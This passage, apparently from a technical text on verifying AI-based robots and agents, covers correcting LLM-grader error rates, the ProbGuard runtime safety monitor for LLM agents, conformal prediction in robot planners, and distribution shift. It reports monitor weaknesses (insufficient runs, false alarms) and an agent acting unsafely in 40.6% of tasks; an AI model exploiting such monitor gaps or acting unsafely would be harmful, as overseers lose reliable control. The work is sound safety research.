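Suppose the grader flags 8% of translations, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. Then the mistranslation rate is e = (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.77, or about 6.5%. Out of 1,000 translations, about 65 are wrong, and the grader flags 52 of them. It also flags about 28 of the 935 correct ones, for a total of 80.

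This formula is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval. Both rates have to come from a sample that people have labelled. When errors are rare, the corrected error rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity of 0.97 comes from 6 false alarms among 200 correct translations, its 95% interval is about 0.94 to 0.99, and the corrected error rate could be from 2% to 9%. At a specificity of 0.92, false alarms alone would account for all the flags.

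*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to barely more than 1. Some real graders are that weak. In the STL tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues, graders rated a wrong translation as more suspicious than a correct one only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging three graders raised this only to 66%, because they often made the same mistakes. On a logic for spatial relations, with a different translator, single graders reached 86% to 89%.

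A grader's rates may not carry over from one task or translator to another. The engineer should estimate these rates separately for each row of a confusion matrix. If the grader misreads polite refusals in the same way as the translator, its sensitivity will be low for refusals even if it is high overall.

### Learning a Markov chain from the whole agent

The engineer knows the rule that the care robot's decision core follows, so the translator's error rates are enough to complete the model. In many newer agents, the language model also chooses the actions, so there is no separate rule to enter. An engineer can instead run the whole agent many times and learn a Markov chain from the recordings.

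Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, built a monitor that works this way. One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The chain comes from these steps:

1. Take the predicates from the safety requirement. Here they are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed".
2. Run the agent and record which predicates are true at each step. Each combination is a state of the chain.
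3. Count how often each state follows each other state. With the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, the next state had the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, a probability of 0.168.
4. Add 1 to the count of every transition that is possible in principle, so that one missing from the recordings does not get a probability of zero.
5. Test whether there is enough data for the guarantee described below. If not, record more runs.

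While the agent works, the monitor looks up the probability, computed with PRISM, that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If that probability is below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The guarantee is that the chain is "probably approximately correct". Write p for the true probability of staying safe and p̂ for the probability in the learned chain. Then

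Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of all possible sets of recordings would lead to a chain whose answer is within 0.1 of the truth.

The number of recordings needed grows with 1/ε² and with how strongly a small error in one transition can affect the final probability. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculated that the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs. They used 30 per task and acknowledge that the published chains therefore lack the guarantee. Their driving experiments also used 30 runs per scenario, fewer than the 185 to 1,016 required for even a weaker guarantee that treats unseen transitions as impossible.

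An ε of 0.1 would also be too loose for the care robot. If the chance of a missing call in the learned chain were 0.088, the true value could be anything from 0 to 0.188. Reducing ε to 0.01 would take roughly a hundred times as many runs.

Recording more runs does not remove every error. If the agent's next action depends on something that no predicate captures, such as a remark a resident made an hour ago, the chain averages over situations that differ in risk. The runs may also differ from real use, because the algorithm samples the agent's inputs uniformly by default and a provider may update the language model afterwards. In the driving experiments, the states come from the vehicle's own perception software, so the chain omits any pedestrian the software fails to detect. The model of the mine-hunting boat similarly omitted the true sea state.

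ProbGuard worked as an alarm. Without it, a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of tasks and completed 59.4%. Warnings in the prompt cut unsafe behaviour to 14.1% and completed tasks to 47.7%. Stopping the agent at the same threshold cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but the agent then completed only 10.4% of its tasks. We have less reason to trust the probabilities themselves. When the driving monitor was set to raise an alarm if the estimated chance of staying safe fell below 50%, it raised one in 75% of the safe test runs. Engineers can adjust the threshold to compensate for such a bias, but they couldn't report the underlying probability as a failure rate.

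In an agent like the care robot, the camera and the language model may tend to fail together. A chain learned from recorded runs would include those failures without anyone having to identify the common cause. But it would give only the total failure rate, not how much of it comes from each network. The engineer would also have to record the runs again after changing the core's rule, whereas a model with separate error rates would need only one new line.

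### How much of this exists

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, an August 2026 survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues that has since been revised, covers 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety in language-model agents. Only one of them, ProbGuard, has a probabilistic model. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings as very low in certainty, because it comes from one study in two domains.

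They also report that no study in the set applied PRISM-style PCTL model checking to agents' plans. This is true only in a narrow sense, because ProbGuard runs PCTL queries in PRISM, but on a Markov chain learned from past behaviour, not on a plan the agent is about to carry out.

The set also missed 11 relevant papers, which Dantas and colleagues found when they repeated their search in September. One describes AgentGuard, which learns an MDP of an agent while the agent runs and applies probabilistic model checking to that MDP. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) does check a language model's decisions against PCTL safety requirements. Its method describes each reachable state of an MDP to the language model in words, converts the answer into an action, and passes the result to Storm. It covers only agents that decide from the present state alone.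 *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) represents the output of a language model as a Markov chain in PRISM's language.

These systems assign probabilities to an agent's actions or to a model's output. A model of the care robot needs measured translation errors, with one row per predicate, and must keep facts apart from beliefs and contain a verified decision core. Researchers have built such models for cameras, measured translation errors and worked out how to correct for a grader's errors, but no published system seems to combine all three for a language model. An engineer who wanted the figure today would therefore have to start by recording and labelling replies. If the error rate proved too high, a method such as ConformalNL2LTL could pass uncertain translations to a stronger model or back to the user.

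## Conformal prediction for language-model classifications

If the care robot's language model misreads too many replies, its engineers can let the model return two labels for a doubtful reply and have the robot check before it acts. Conformal prediction chooses which labels to return, so that the prediction set misses the true label no more often than an error level the engineers set in advance, such as 5%. A confusion matrix only measures the model's existing error rate.

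### From scores to a prediction set

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the model was not trained on. Suppose the testers have 99 replies, each labelled with what the resident meant, and choose an error level of 5%.

1. For each reply, they take the probability that the language model gave to the correct label and subtract it from 1. The result is the reply's score, and a high score means that the model did badly.
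2. They sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the threshold.
3. For a new reply, the robot computes a score for every possible label, as if that label were correct. The labels with scores at or below the threshold form the prediction set.

If the threshold is 0.80, a label gets into the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.20:

| Reply | Consent | Refusal | Prediction set |
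|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, please" | 0.98 | 0.02 | consent |
| "I'm fine, love" | 0.35 | 0.65 | consent, refusal |
| "You'll only worry my daughter" | 0.85 | 0.15 | consent |

The speaker of the last reply meant to refuse, so the prediction set for that reply does not contain the true label. With a threshold below 0.5, some sets would be empty, and the robot should treat a reply with an empty set as one it could not read.

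The guarantee comes from ranking the new reply's score, computed for its true label, among the 99 calibration scores, from smallest to largest. If all 100 replies are independent draws from the same population, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In places 1 to 95, at most 94 calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed the 95th smallest, and the true label is in the set. Without ties, the true label is missing only in the other five places, so the coverage is 95/100. Ties can only raise it. For n calibration examples and an error level ε, the threshold is the calibration score in place ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.

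The argument does not depend on how good the language model is. A poor model gets high scores on the calibration set, which raises the threshold and puts both labels into more of the sets. Coverage stays the same, but the robot has to check more often.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the testers might have collected, but a robot is deployed with only one. With 99 examples, the coverage from a single calibration set will usually lie between 90% and 98%. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed this with a stricter threshold. They had 400 examples and wanted 99% of all possible calibration sets to give the promised coverage. For 95% coverage, their formula sets the threshold at the 390th smallest score, while the basic rule uses the 381st. An engineer putting the error level into a model of one particular robot should use this stricter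 version.

### Prediction sets as choices in an MDP

A set with two labels leaves the decision core with an unresolved choice. The engineer can represent it as a nondeterministic choice, which turns the Markov chain into an MDP. Suppose the testers calibrate at an error level of 2% and then count the sets on fresh replies:

| What the resident meant | Only consent | Only refusal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
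| Consent | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| Refusal | 1% | 91% | 8% |

In the care robot's model, `mdp` replaces `dtmc`, and these lines replace the two commands that read the reply:

```
  set : [0..3] init 0;   // 1 = consent, 2 = refusal, 3 = both

  [] step=1 & set=0 & wish=1 ->
       0.92:(set'=1) + 0.02:(set'=2) + 0.06:(set'=3);
  [] step=1 & set=0 & wish=2 ->
       0.01:(set'=1) + 0.91:(set'=2) + 0.08:(set'=3);
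  [consent] step=1 & (set=1 | set=3) -> (b_reply'=1)&(step'=2);
  [refusal] step=1 & (set=2 | set=3) -> (b_reply'=2)&(step'=2);
```

When `set` is 3, both of the last two commands are available, and the model checker tries each. `Pmax` returns 0.117 for a missing call and 0.086 for a call against a refusal. No actual core could do that badly on both, because the checker's policy can see the resident's true wish and always picks the wrong label. A real core has to follow the same rule whatever the resident wants:

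| What the core does with two labels | No call for a resident who wants help | Call against a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Treats them as a refusal | 0.117 | 0.010 |
| Treats them as consent | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Asks a person, who answers correctly | 0.059 | 0.010 |

The original robot, which always took the more likely label, had failure rates of 0.088 and 0.029. Asking a person lowers both rates, whereas asking every resident the same question twice lowered one and raised the other. The robot asks a person in only 6% to 8% of conversations. If the person gives the wrong answer one time in twenty, the two rates rise to 0.062 and 0.013. The engineer can compute these rates by adding that error to the model.

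An engineer could also skip the count and rely only on the coverage guarantee. Suppose the guarantee limits missing labels to 2% for consents and 2% for refusals. It does not limit how often the set contains both labels, so the model must allow for both in the other 98% of cases. If the core picks a label itself, in the worst case it always picks wrongly, and the bound on calls against a refusal is 0.96, which is too high to be useful. If it asks a person who answers correctly, only missing labels can cause a wrong call, and the bound is 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.019. A coverage guarantee is therefore useful only if the agent can do something safe when it gets more than one label.

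### An average that can hide every refusal

The calculation above assumed a 2% limit on the error rate for each meaning, because the model has one row for each true state. However, the standard guarantee is marginal, which means it only limits the average error rate over all replies.

Suppose 4 of the 99 calibration replies are refusals that the language model misclassifies as clear consent. They receive the highest scores, ranking 96th to 99th in ascending order. The threshold is the 95th score, which belongs to the consent that the model classified least accurately, so the four refusals do not affect it. In use, the model classifies every refusal as consent, and the prediction set for a refusal never includes the correct label. Refusals make up 4% of replies, so coverage is still 96% and the 95% guarantee holds.

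An engineer who entered 5% in the row for refusals would compute a probability of 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048 that the robot calls despite a refusal, when the true probability is 0.96.

If a class makes up a share s of the replies, a marginal error level of ε guarantees only that the error rate within that class is at most ε/s. For consents, this bound is 0.05 / 0.96, or 5.2%, which is close to the marginal level. For refusals, it is 0.05 / 0.04, or 125%, which provides no limit because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The bound is weaker for rarer classes, and the cases that an ethical requirement protects are often rare.

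A much stricter error level would avoid this problem. Limiting the error on refusals to 5% would require a marginal level of 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2%. That takes at least 499 calibration replies, and with that many, the threshold would be the highest calibration score. Nearly every doubtful consent would then get two labels.

### A threshold for each class

Class-conditional calibration is more direct. The testers split the calibration set by true label and compute a separate threshold for each part. When a new reply comes in, the robot compares the score for "consent" with the consent threshold and the score for "refusal" with the refusal threshold, so it doesn't need to know the true label. A new refusal is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration refusals, and the same holds for consents. The ranking argument therefore applies within each class and gives each row of the model its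 own bound.

Each class also needs enough examples of its own. At a 5% level, the threshold is the score ranked ⌈0.95 × (n + 1)⌉ from the smallest among the class's n scores, which exists only if n is at least 19. With 18 refusals, the threshold would be the 19th smallest of 18 scores. The only safe option is then to use no threshold, so "refusal" goes into every set and the robot checks after every reply that sounds like consent. A 1% level requires at least 99 examples per class.

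If testers record replies as they come and 4% are refusals, they need about 475 replies to get 19 refusals. They can save effort by searching specifically for refusals, as long as the ones they find are typical.

Nineteen refusals is the bare minimum. The threshold is then the highest of the 19 scores, so one badly misread refusal can raise it enough that many plain consents get two labels. Coverage also depends heavily on which 19 refusals the testers collect, and about one calibration set in twenty would give coverage below 85%. To be 95% confident that coverage for refusals is at least 95%, the testers need 59 refusals.

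Even this bound averages over direct and indirect refusals. If one refusal in seven is indirect, a 5% bound allows the set to miss up to 35% of the indirect ones, unless the testers calibrate those as a separate class.

The same applies to cameras, where the classes are true states such as positions on a taxiway. TaxiNet's model has 15 combinations of position and heading, so calibrating at a 5% level would require at least 19 images of each. For a network that estimates a distance in metres, the score is the size of the error and the prediction set is a range around the estimate. If errors grow with distance, a single threshold gives a range that is too wide for near objects and too narrow for far ones. A model checker that uses this range would underestimate the risk in the states where the network is least accurate. The engineer can avoid this by calibrating each band of distance separately,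 as with the pedestrian detectors' confusion matrices. The true band is unknown when the system runs, so the prediction set has to include every distance that passes the threshold for that distance's band.

### Guarantees for a whole run

Many agents make a series of classifications. If each of 20 steps has an error level of 1%, the probability that at least one prediction set omits the correct label can be as high as 20%. Even if the errors were independent, it could still be about 18%. To keep this probability to at most 5% without assuming independence, each step would need an error level of 0.25%, which requires at least 399 calibration examples.

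The ranking argument also has a problem, because the steps of a run are not independent draws from one population. What a robot sees at step 5 depends on what it did in steps 1 to 4.

Ren and colleagues solved both problems by calibrating on whole runs. Each calibration example is a complete run with the correct label at every step, and its score is the worst score of any step. The testers sort these scores and choose the threshold as before, and the robot applies it at every step of a new run. If the new run's worst score is at or below the threshold, so are all its other scores, and every set contains its true label. At a 5% level, this holds for at least 95% of runs, regardless of their length.

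The calibration runs assume that the robot acted correctly at every earlier step. This assumption causes no problem in deployment, because a run satisfies it until the first missing label, and the calculation already counts any run with a missing label as a failure.

Using whole runs saves the testers little labelling when hard steps are scattered at random. Nineteen runs of 20 steps contain 380 labelled steps, nearly as many as the 399 single examples, and in both cases the threshold is the highest score. Using whole runs does save labelling when hard steps cluster. With 99 runs, the four worst runs don't affect the threshold, even if one of them has a dozen bad steps because the resident had a heavy cold.

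A guarantee for a whole run cannot be expressed as a transition probability, which applies to a single step. The engineer can instead build the model as if every set contained the true label, compute the worst case, and add the error level at the end. Suppose a resident has twelve episodes of distress in a year and wants help each time. If the robot asks a person whenever a set contains two labels, only the perception component can cause a missing call in this model. If errors are independent, the probability of at least one missing call in the year is 1 − 0.96¹² = 0.39. Adding 5% for sets that omit the true label gives an upper bound of 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the original robot. But a run here is a year in one household, so the calibration set would have to cover at least 19 such years.

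### Systems that ask for help

Ren and colleagues built KnowNo, which applies conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". KnowNo then asks the model a multiple-choice question about which option is right and uses the probabilities of the five answer letters as the scores. If the prediction set has one option, the robot carries it out, and otherwise a person chooses.

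*Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) introduced HERACLEs, a later planner that uses the language model for less of the planning. The user writes a mission as an LTL formula in which each proposition is a small task in plain English, such as "deliver an apple to location E". A symbolic planner chooses the next task, and the language model chooses the robot's actions for that task from a list of 17. If the prediction set has more than one action, the robot first requests a different task from the planner and asks a person for help only if there is none. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extended the approach to teams of robots. Each robot has its own prediction sets, so the user can see which robot needs help, and the guarantee covers the whole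 team's plan.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds an LTL formula one operator or proposition at a time, whereas both planners produce actions. At each step it asks GPT-4o the same question ten times and uses each answer's share of the responses as its probability, so it also works with models whose providers do not reveal probabilities. If the prediction set has more than one answer, the system asks a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and keeps only the answers that are in both models' sets. If more than one is left, it asks the user. Each calibration formula's score is based on the lowest share that the correct answer received from either model at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole formula.

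| System and test | Guarantee covers | Target | Correct | Asks a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, kitchen tasks | One choice of action | 85% | 87% | 67% of tasks |
| KnowNo, sorting food | The plan | 75% | 76% | 92% of trials |
| HERACLEs, Llama 2-13B | The plan | 95% | 97.2% | 12% help rate |
| HERACLEs, Llama 3-8B | The plan | 95% | 98.1% | 24% help rate |
| ConformalNL2LTL | The formula | 95% | 94.4% | Never |
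| ConformalNL2LTL | The formula | 99% | 99.2% | 4% of formulas |

All the systems came close to their targets or exceeded them, but the trade-offs differed widely. KnowNo's robot got three out of four plans right, but it asked for help in nine out of ten trials to do so. Without any help, it got 41% of the plans right. The sorting task was deliberately ambiguous, since the language model was told only some of the person's food preferences.

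A better language model mainly reduces how often the system asks for help. In the kitchen test, Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which tended to choose options D and E. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the share of tasks in which the system asked for help rose to 86%. With a 95% target, HERACLEs needed help in under 3% of cases with GPT-3.5, compared with 12% and 24% with the two Llama models.

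How engineers divide up the task can matter just as much. Wang, Tong and colleagues wrote a four-delivery mission in four ways. The help rate was 10% when each delivery was a separate task and 85% when all four were in a single task. On their usual missions, KnowNo had to plan the whole mission from an English description and needed help in 67% to 87% of cases. In ConformalNL2LTL, the second model reduced the need for help. Without it, the user had to step in for 36.5% of formulas at the 99% target.

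HERACLEs's results are less reassuring for a robot that keeps one calibration set, because Wang, Tong and colleagues collected a new set of 20 runs for each test mission and so tested the average over calibration sets. If such a robot used the highest of its 20 scores as the threshold, it would have about a 5% chance of coverage below 86%. Switching tasks may also weaken the guarantee. The calibration runs follow the correct plan for a mission, but the robot drops tasks on which the language model was uncertain, and the proof appears to treat these as the same kind of run.

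In ConformalNL2LTL, if the correct answer at any step is not among the ten that a model gives, its share is 0 and the whole formula gets the worst possible score. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated on 200 formulas, so at the 99% target the threshold is the 199th smallest score. Two formulas with such a step are therefore enough to raise the threshold to the maximum. The prediction set would then formally contain every possible answer, and the user could not choose from it.

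None of the guarantees covers what happens after the choice. In the kitchen test, 87% of the plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target. The proofs assume that the robot carries out its actions without error and that the person always picks the right option. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, so their guarantee does not cover perception errors. None of these systems passes its prediction sets to a model checker, where an engineer could give each of these errors a probability.

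A helpful user can say which bowl they meant, but few could choose between the operators U and F. A home robot would have to translate the options back into ordinary sentences, which can also introduce errors.

### Accepting a formula or abstaining

SCP-NL2TL, whose tests supplied some of the translation error rates above, either accepts a translation or abstains. It does not return a set, because a planner can carry out only one formula. Wang, Luo and colleagues give each translation a suspicion score with two equal parts. For the first part, one language model translates the formula back into English and another compares the result with the instruction. The second part is the share of five repeated translations that fall outside the largest group with the same meaning.

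The threshold comes from conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction that limits an average loss in place of a rate of missing labels. The loss here is 1 if the system accepts a wrong formula and 0 otherwise. The system uses the highest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration translations, k is the number of wrong ones that the threshold would accept, and α is the risk budget. The added 1 in the numerator assumes the worst about the next translation. With 600 examples and a budget of 10%, the threshold may let through 59 wrong formulas.

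The results at that budget depended on how good the translator was:

| Logic | Wrong before selection | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SpaTiaL, for spatial relations | about 15% | 88.9% |
| STL | about 48% | 34.7% |
| LTL | 50% to 65% | None |

For STL, a perfect score could have accepted at most about 62% of the translations within the budget, and an uninformative score would have accepted about 21%.

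Repeated translations alone gave scores that were too coarse. With five samples, the score can take only a few values, so the threshold must accept or reject large groups together. For STL, the group with full agreement contained about 161 wrong translations out of 600, so no budget below 27% was possible. Back-translation gives finer scores, and combining the two methods lowered the smallest possible budget to about 5%.

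Calibrating by group also mattered here. With instructions of all difficulties in one calibration set, the system rejected every LTL formula, because the shortest instructions had the most errors and used up the error budget for all the others. When Wang, Luo and colleagues calibrated each level of difficulty separately, the system could accept some of the longest instructions even at a budget of 5%.

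An ordinary conformal threshold on the same scores exceeded the risk budget in 13 of 18 STL settings, because it controls a different quantity. In one setting with a 5% budget, it accepted wrong formulas for 35% of all instructions, while SCP-NL2TL abstained on all of them. Risk control stayed within the budget in all 18 settings, to within the test's sampling error.

The 10% is a share of all instructions, including those on which the system abstains. An engineer can use it as the probability that a randomly drawn instruction leads the agent to act on a wrong formula. The error rate among accepted formulas can be much higher. For STL, the system accepts 34.7% of instructions, so if wrong formulas reach the full 10% allowed, they make up 0.10 / 0.347, or 29%, of those accepted. A user who rephrases the instruction after every abstention until the system accepts one would face that 29% error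 rate, assuming that each attempt is like a fresh random draw. A model of such an agent has to include the repeated attempts, because the guarantee applies to each attempt rather than to the formula finally accepted, which is the one that can cause harm.

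## Distribution shift and measured error rates

Measured error rates hold only while conditions match those in the tests. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that they do and leave relaxing this assumption to future research. Collecting more test images under the same conditions doesn't help, because a million daytime images give a very precise error rate only for daytime.

Some changes in conditions do no harm, though, so an engineer has to know which ones make a confusion matrix wrong and how much they can change the model checking result.

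### Which changes break a confusion matrix

Each row of a confusion matrix covers one true state, so a change in how often that state occurs does not change the row. If the care robot moves from a resident who is in distress one evening in a hundred to one who is in distress one evening in ten, it will encounter more cases of distress but still miss 4% of them.

This kind of change is called label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give a short proof that it is harmless to the rows. The network's answer depends on the true state only through what the camera records. If each state looks the same as before, each answer is therefore as likely as before:

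if p(x | y) = q(x | y), then p(ŷ | y) = q(ŷ | y)

Here y is the true state, x the image, ŷ the network's output, p the old distribution and q the new one. Testers can collect images of each taxiway position in any proportions because the Markov chain determines how often the aircraft reaches each position.

Rates conditioned on the network's answer do change. Suppose the robot also raises a false alarm on 2% of the evenings when the resident is well. Then 33% of its alarms are real in the first home, and 84% are real in the second. Using such a figure in a model can cause errors even if nothing looks different. For example, the formula that builds a pedestrian matrix from recall and precision is correct only if pedestrians, other objects and empty scenes are equally common in the test set. If pedestrians appeared in one image out of ten, the formula would give a false-alarm rate 4.5 times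 too high.

A change in how a state looks is more serious. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. This is covariate shift, in which the images change but the correct label for any given image stays the same. A row averages over all the images of a state, so a new mix of images can change the row even if the network is unchanged.

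TaxiNet's error rate differs greatly between bright and dark images. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, sorted Boeing's taxiway images into these two groups and found that the network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. The kinds of error also differed. When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, TaxiNet classified the heading as straight in 964 bright images and as left in 44. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621. The main path off the taxiway starts with this misclassification. The 30% rate in the original matrix averages two very different rates and is accurate for neither lighting condition.

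The meaning of a label can also change, which is called concept shift. Suppose a care home decides that "maybe later" counts as a refusal. The residents talk as before and the language model classifies their replies as before, but some of its classifications are now wrong. If a state never occurred in the tests, the table of measured error rates has no row for it. Lipton and colleagues' result does not cover this case, because their method needs test examples of every state that can occur in use.

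Whether a change is harmless also depends on how finely the engineer has divided the states. The language model's 3% error rate on refusals was an average of 1% for direct refusals and 15% for indirect ones. In a home where half the refusals are indirect, the average is 8%, and the row for refusals is wrong. If the probabilistic model had separate states for direct and indirect refusals, the same change would only alter how often each occurs, and both rows would still be valid. Testers would then need enough examples of each.

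A new task can shift the distribution, just as a new place can. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* points out that a cleaning robot and a robot delivering medical supplies encounter different distributions in the same hospital. A matrix measured on one robot may be wrong for the other, even if both use the same camera and network.

### The care robot at night

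Suppose the perception component misses 15% of distress cases at night, compared with 4% by day. The probability that a resident who wants help gets no call rises from 0.088 to

1 − 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.19

The robot meets the requirement `P<=0.1` during the day but not at night, even though its decision core is unchanged and every proof about the core still holds. Over twelve episodes, the probability of at least one missing call rises from 0.67 during the day to 0.92 at night.

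The other requirement looks slightly better at night. The chance that the robot calls despite a refusal falls from 0.029 to 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.026, because it detects distress less often and so asks fewer people.

The robot's own records are not enough to calculate the new miss rate, because the robot forms no belief and logs nothing when it misses a case. A night with many missed cases can therefore produce a log with few detections, as would a night when everyone slept well.

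Lipton and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle with a system that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. For months it reports pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, and then in January the figure is 5%. If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, the old confusion matrix is valid and they can use it to work out how common the disease has become, without any new labels. For the care robot's replies, let s be the share of residents who refuse. The language model reads 5% of consents and 97% of refusals as refusals, so

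share read as refusal = 0.05 × (1 − s) + 0.97 × s

If the robot reads 12% of replies as refusals, s is 0.07 / 0.92, or 7.6%. The same algebra corrects for a grader's errors.

But the 12% could also arise if everyone consents and a loud television has raised the rate of misread consents from 5% to 12%. The method would still report 7.6% refusals. Lipton and colleagues say that the task is impossible without some assumption about what has stayed the same. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025), which builds on their estimator, still assumes that each class looks as it did before. A sudden change in a network's answers is a good reason to investigate, but someone has to label new cases to find out whether the rows have changed.

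### How far the computed probability can move

An engineer who knows only that the rows have changed a little can still put a general bound on the damage. The bound uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. For a row with two outcomes, this distance is the size of the change in either probability, so a rise in missed cases from 4% to 15% gives a distance of 0.11.

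Suppose no row of the Markov chain moves by more than e. Start the old chain and the new chain in the same state and draw their next steps together. One can always arrange the draw so that both chains go to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e, while each still follows its own row. If they do, they are again in the same state and the argument repeats. After T steps, the two runs are identical with probability at least (1 − e)^T. Identical runs either both satisfy a property or both violate it. So the probability of any event within T steps can change by at most

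1 − (1 − e)^T

| Steps | e = 0.02 | e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

With e = 0.02 and 30 steps, if the computed failure probability is 0.05, the actual probability in the new conditions could be anywhere from 0 to 0.50, a range too wide to be of much use. To keep the change within 0.01 over 30 steps, each row must change by at most about 0.0003. Very few test sets are large enough to confirm a limit that small.

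In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, Bian and Abate (2017) prove this bound for a wider class of models, including ones with continuous states. They also show that no smaller bound holds in general. Their example compares a state that can never lead to an event with one that has a chance e of leading to it at every step. The probabilities that the event has happened within T steps are 0 and 1 − (1 − e)^T, so they differ by exactly the bound.

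For a particular system, the bound can be far too high. It treats the two runs as having nothing in common after they first differ, but a taxiing aircraft usually corrects a bad reading after the next image. An engineer can get a tighter result by replacing each probability in the model with a range extending e on either side of it, then running the model checker on the resulting interval MDP. This analysis accounts for the controller's corrections.

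The simple bound is good enough in short episodes. At night, only one of the care robot's rows changes, and the robot uses that row once, so the bound is 0.11, close to the actual rise in missing calls of 0.105.

Both calculations need a value for e. Unless the engineer is willing to guess, that again requires labelled data from the new conditions.

### Checking an old model against a new environment

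*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure that produces a safety claim for the original environment, then uses data from a new environment to compute how confident one can be that the claim holds there.

1. Divide the true states and the network's estimates into small tiles. In the original environment, collect many estimates for each state and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the rate of each one, corrected for the number of possible estimates.
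2. Use the controller and the dynamics to find which tiles the system can reach next from the corners of each tile. Together with the intervals, this gives an interval MDP.
3. Compute the lowest probability that the system satisfies its requirement. Call this 1 − β.
4. Collect labelled runs in the new environment. For each state, start from a uniform Dirichlet prior, which treats every possible row of error rates as equally plausible, and add the new counts. This gives a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each row is in the light of the data.
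5. Draw many rows from the posterior and count the share that lies entirely within the old intervals. This share is the conformance confidence for that state. Combine the values for all states into one figure, 1 − γ.

The result is a nested guarantee, with one probability inside another:

Pr[ Pr(the system satisfies the requirement in the new environment) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ

The outer probability is a measure of how far to trust the inner one. (The theorem as printed has the old environment in the inner probability, but the proof is about the new one.)

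The care robot's miss rate shows how the check works. The original 8 misses in 200 trials gave an interval of 1.7% to 7.7%. With different results from a new home, the posterior gives these confidences:

| New labelled cases | Misses | Confidence that the rate is still within 1.7% to 7.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 97% |
| 20 | 1 | 44% |
| 200, at night | 30 | under 0.1% |

The second row has nearly the same miss rate as the first, but with only 20 cases the true rate could easily be outside the interval. Low confidence can therefore mean either that the environment has changed or that there is too little data to tell.

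Wider intervals in the first step make it easier for a new environment to conform. But the model checker must then account for worse error rates, so the guaranteed probability of success falls. Peper and colleagues found this trade-off in both of their case studies.

#### The test results

In the main case study, a simulated agent must come within 2 units of a waypoint in at most 100 steps without hitting a barrier behind it. The agent knows its own position exactly but has only noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. The model had about 16,000 transitions and took two minutes to build on a laptop. From the usual starting corner, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.69.

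They then created new environments by adding a constant offset to the estimates, and collected 1,000 runs in each:

| Offset | Successful runs | Conformance confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0.00 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0.00 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0.00 |

The confidence was 0.00 in all ten shifted environments, so almost any threshold separates them from the unshifted ones. But an offset of 2.45 is enough to make the agent fail half the time, so someone who just counted the failures in the same 1,000 runs would also have noticed the problem.

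A small shift that reduces the success rate to, say, 90% would be a more useful test, but Peper and colleagues excluded all offsets between 0 and 2.45 because they could not conclusively label them as shifted or unshifted. They counted an environment as shifted only if its measured success rate was clearly below the range that PRISM had computed, which began at 0.58. We can therefore learn little from the results about how well the check detects moderate shifts.

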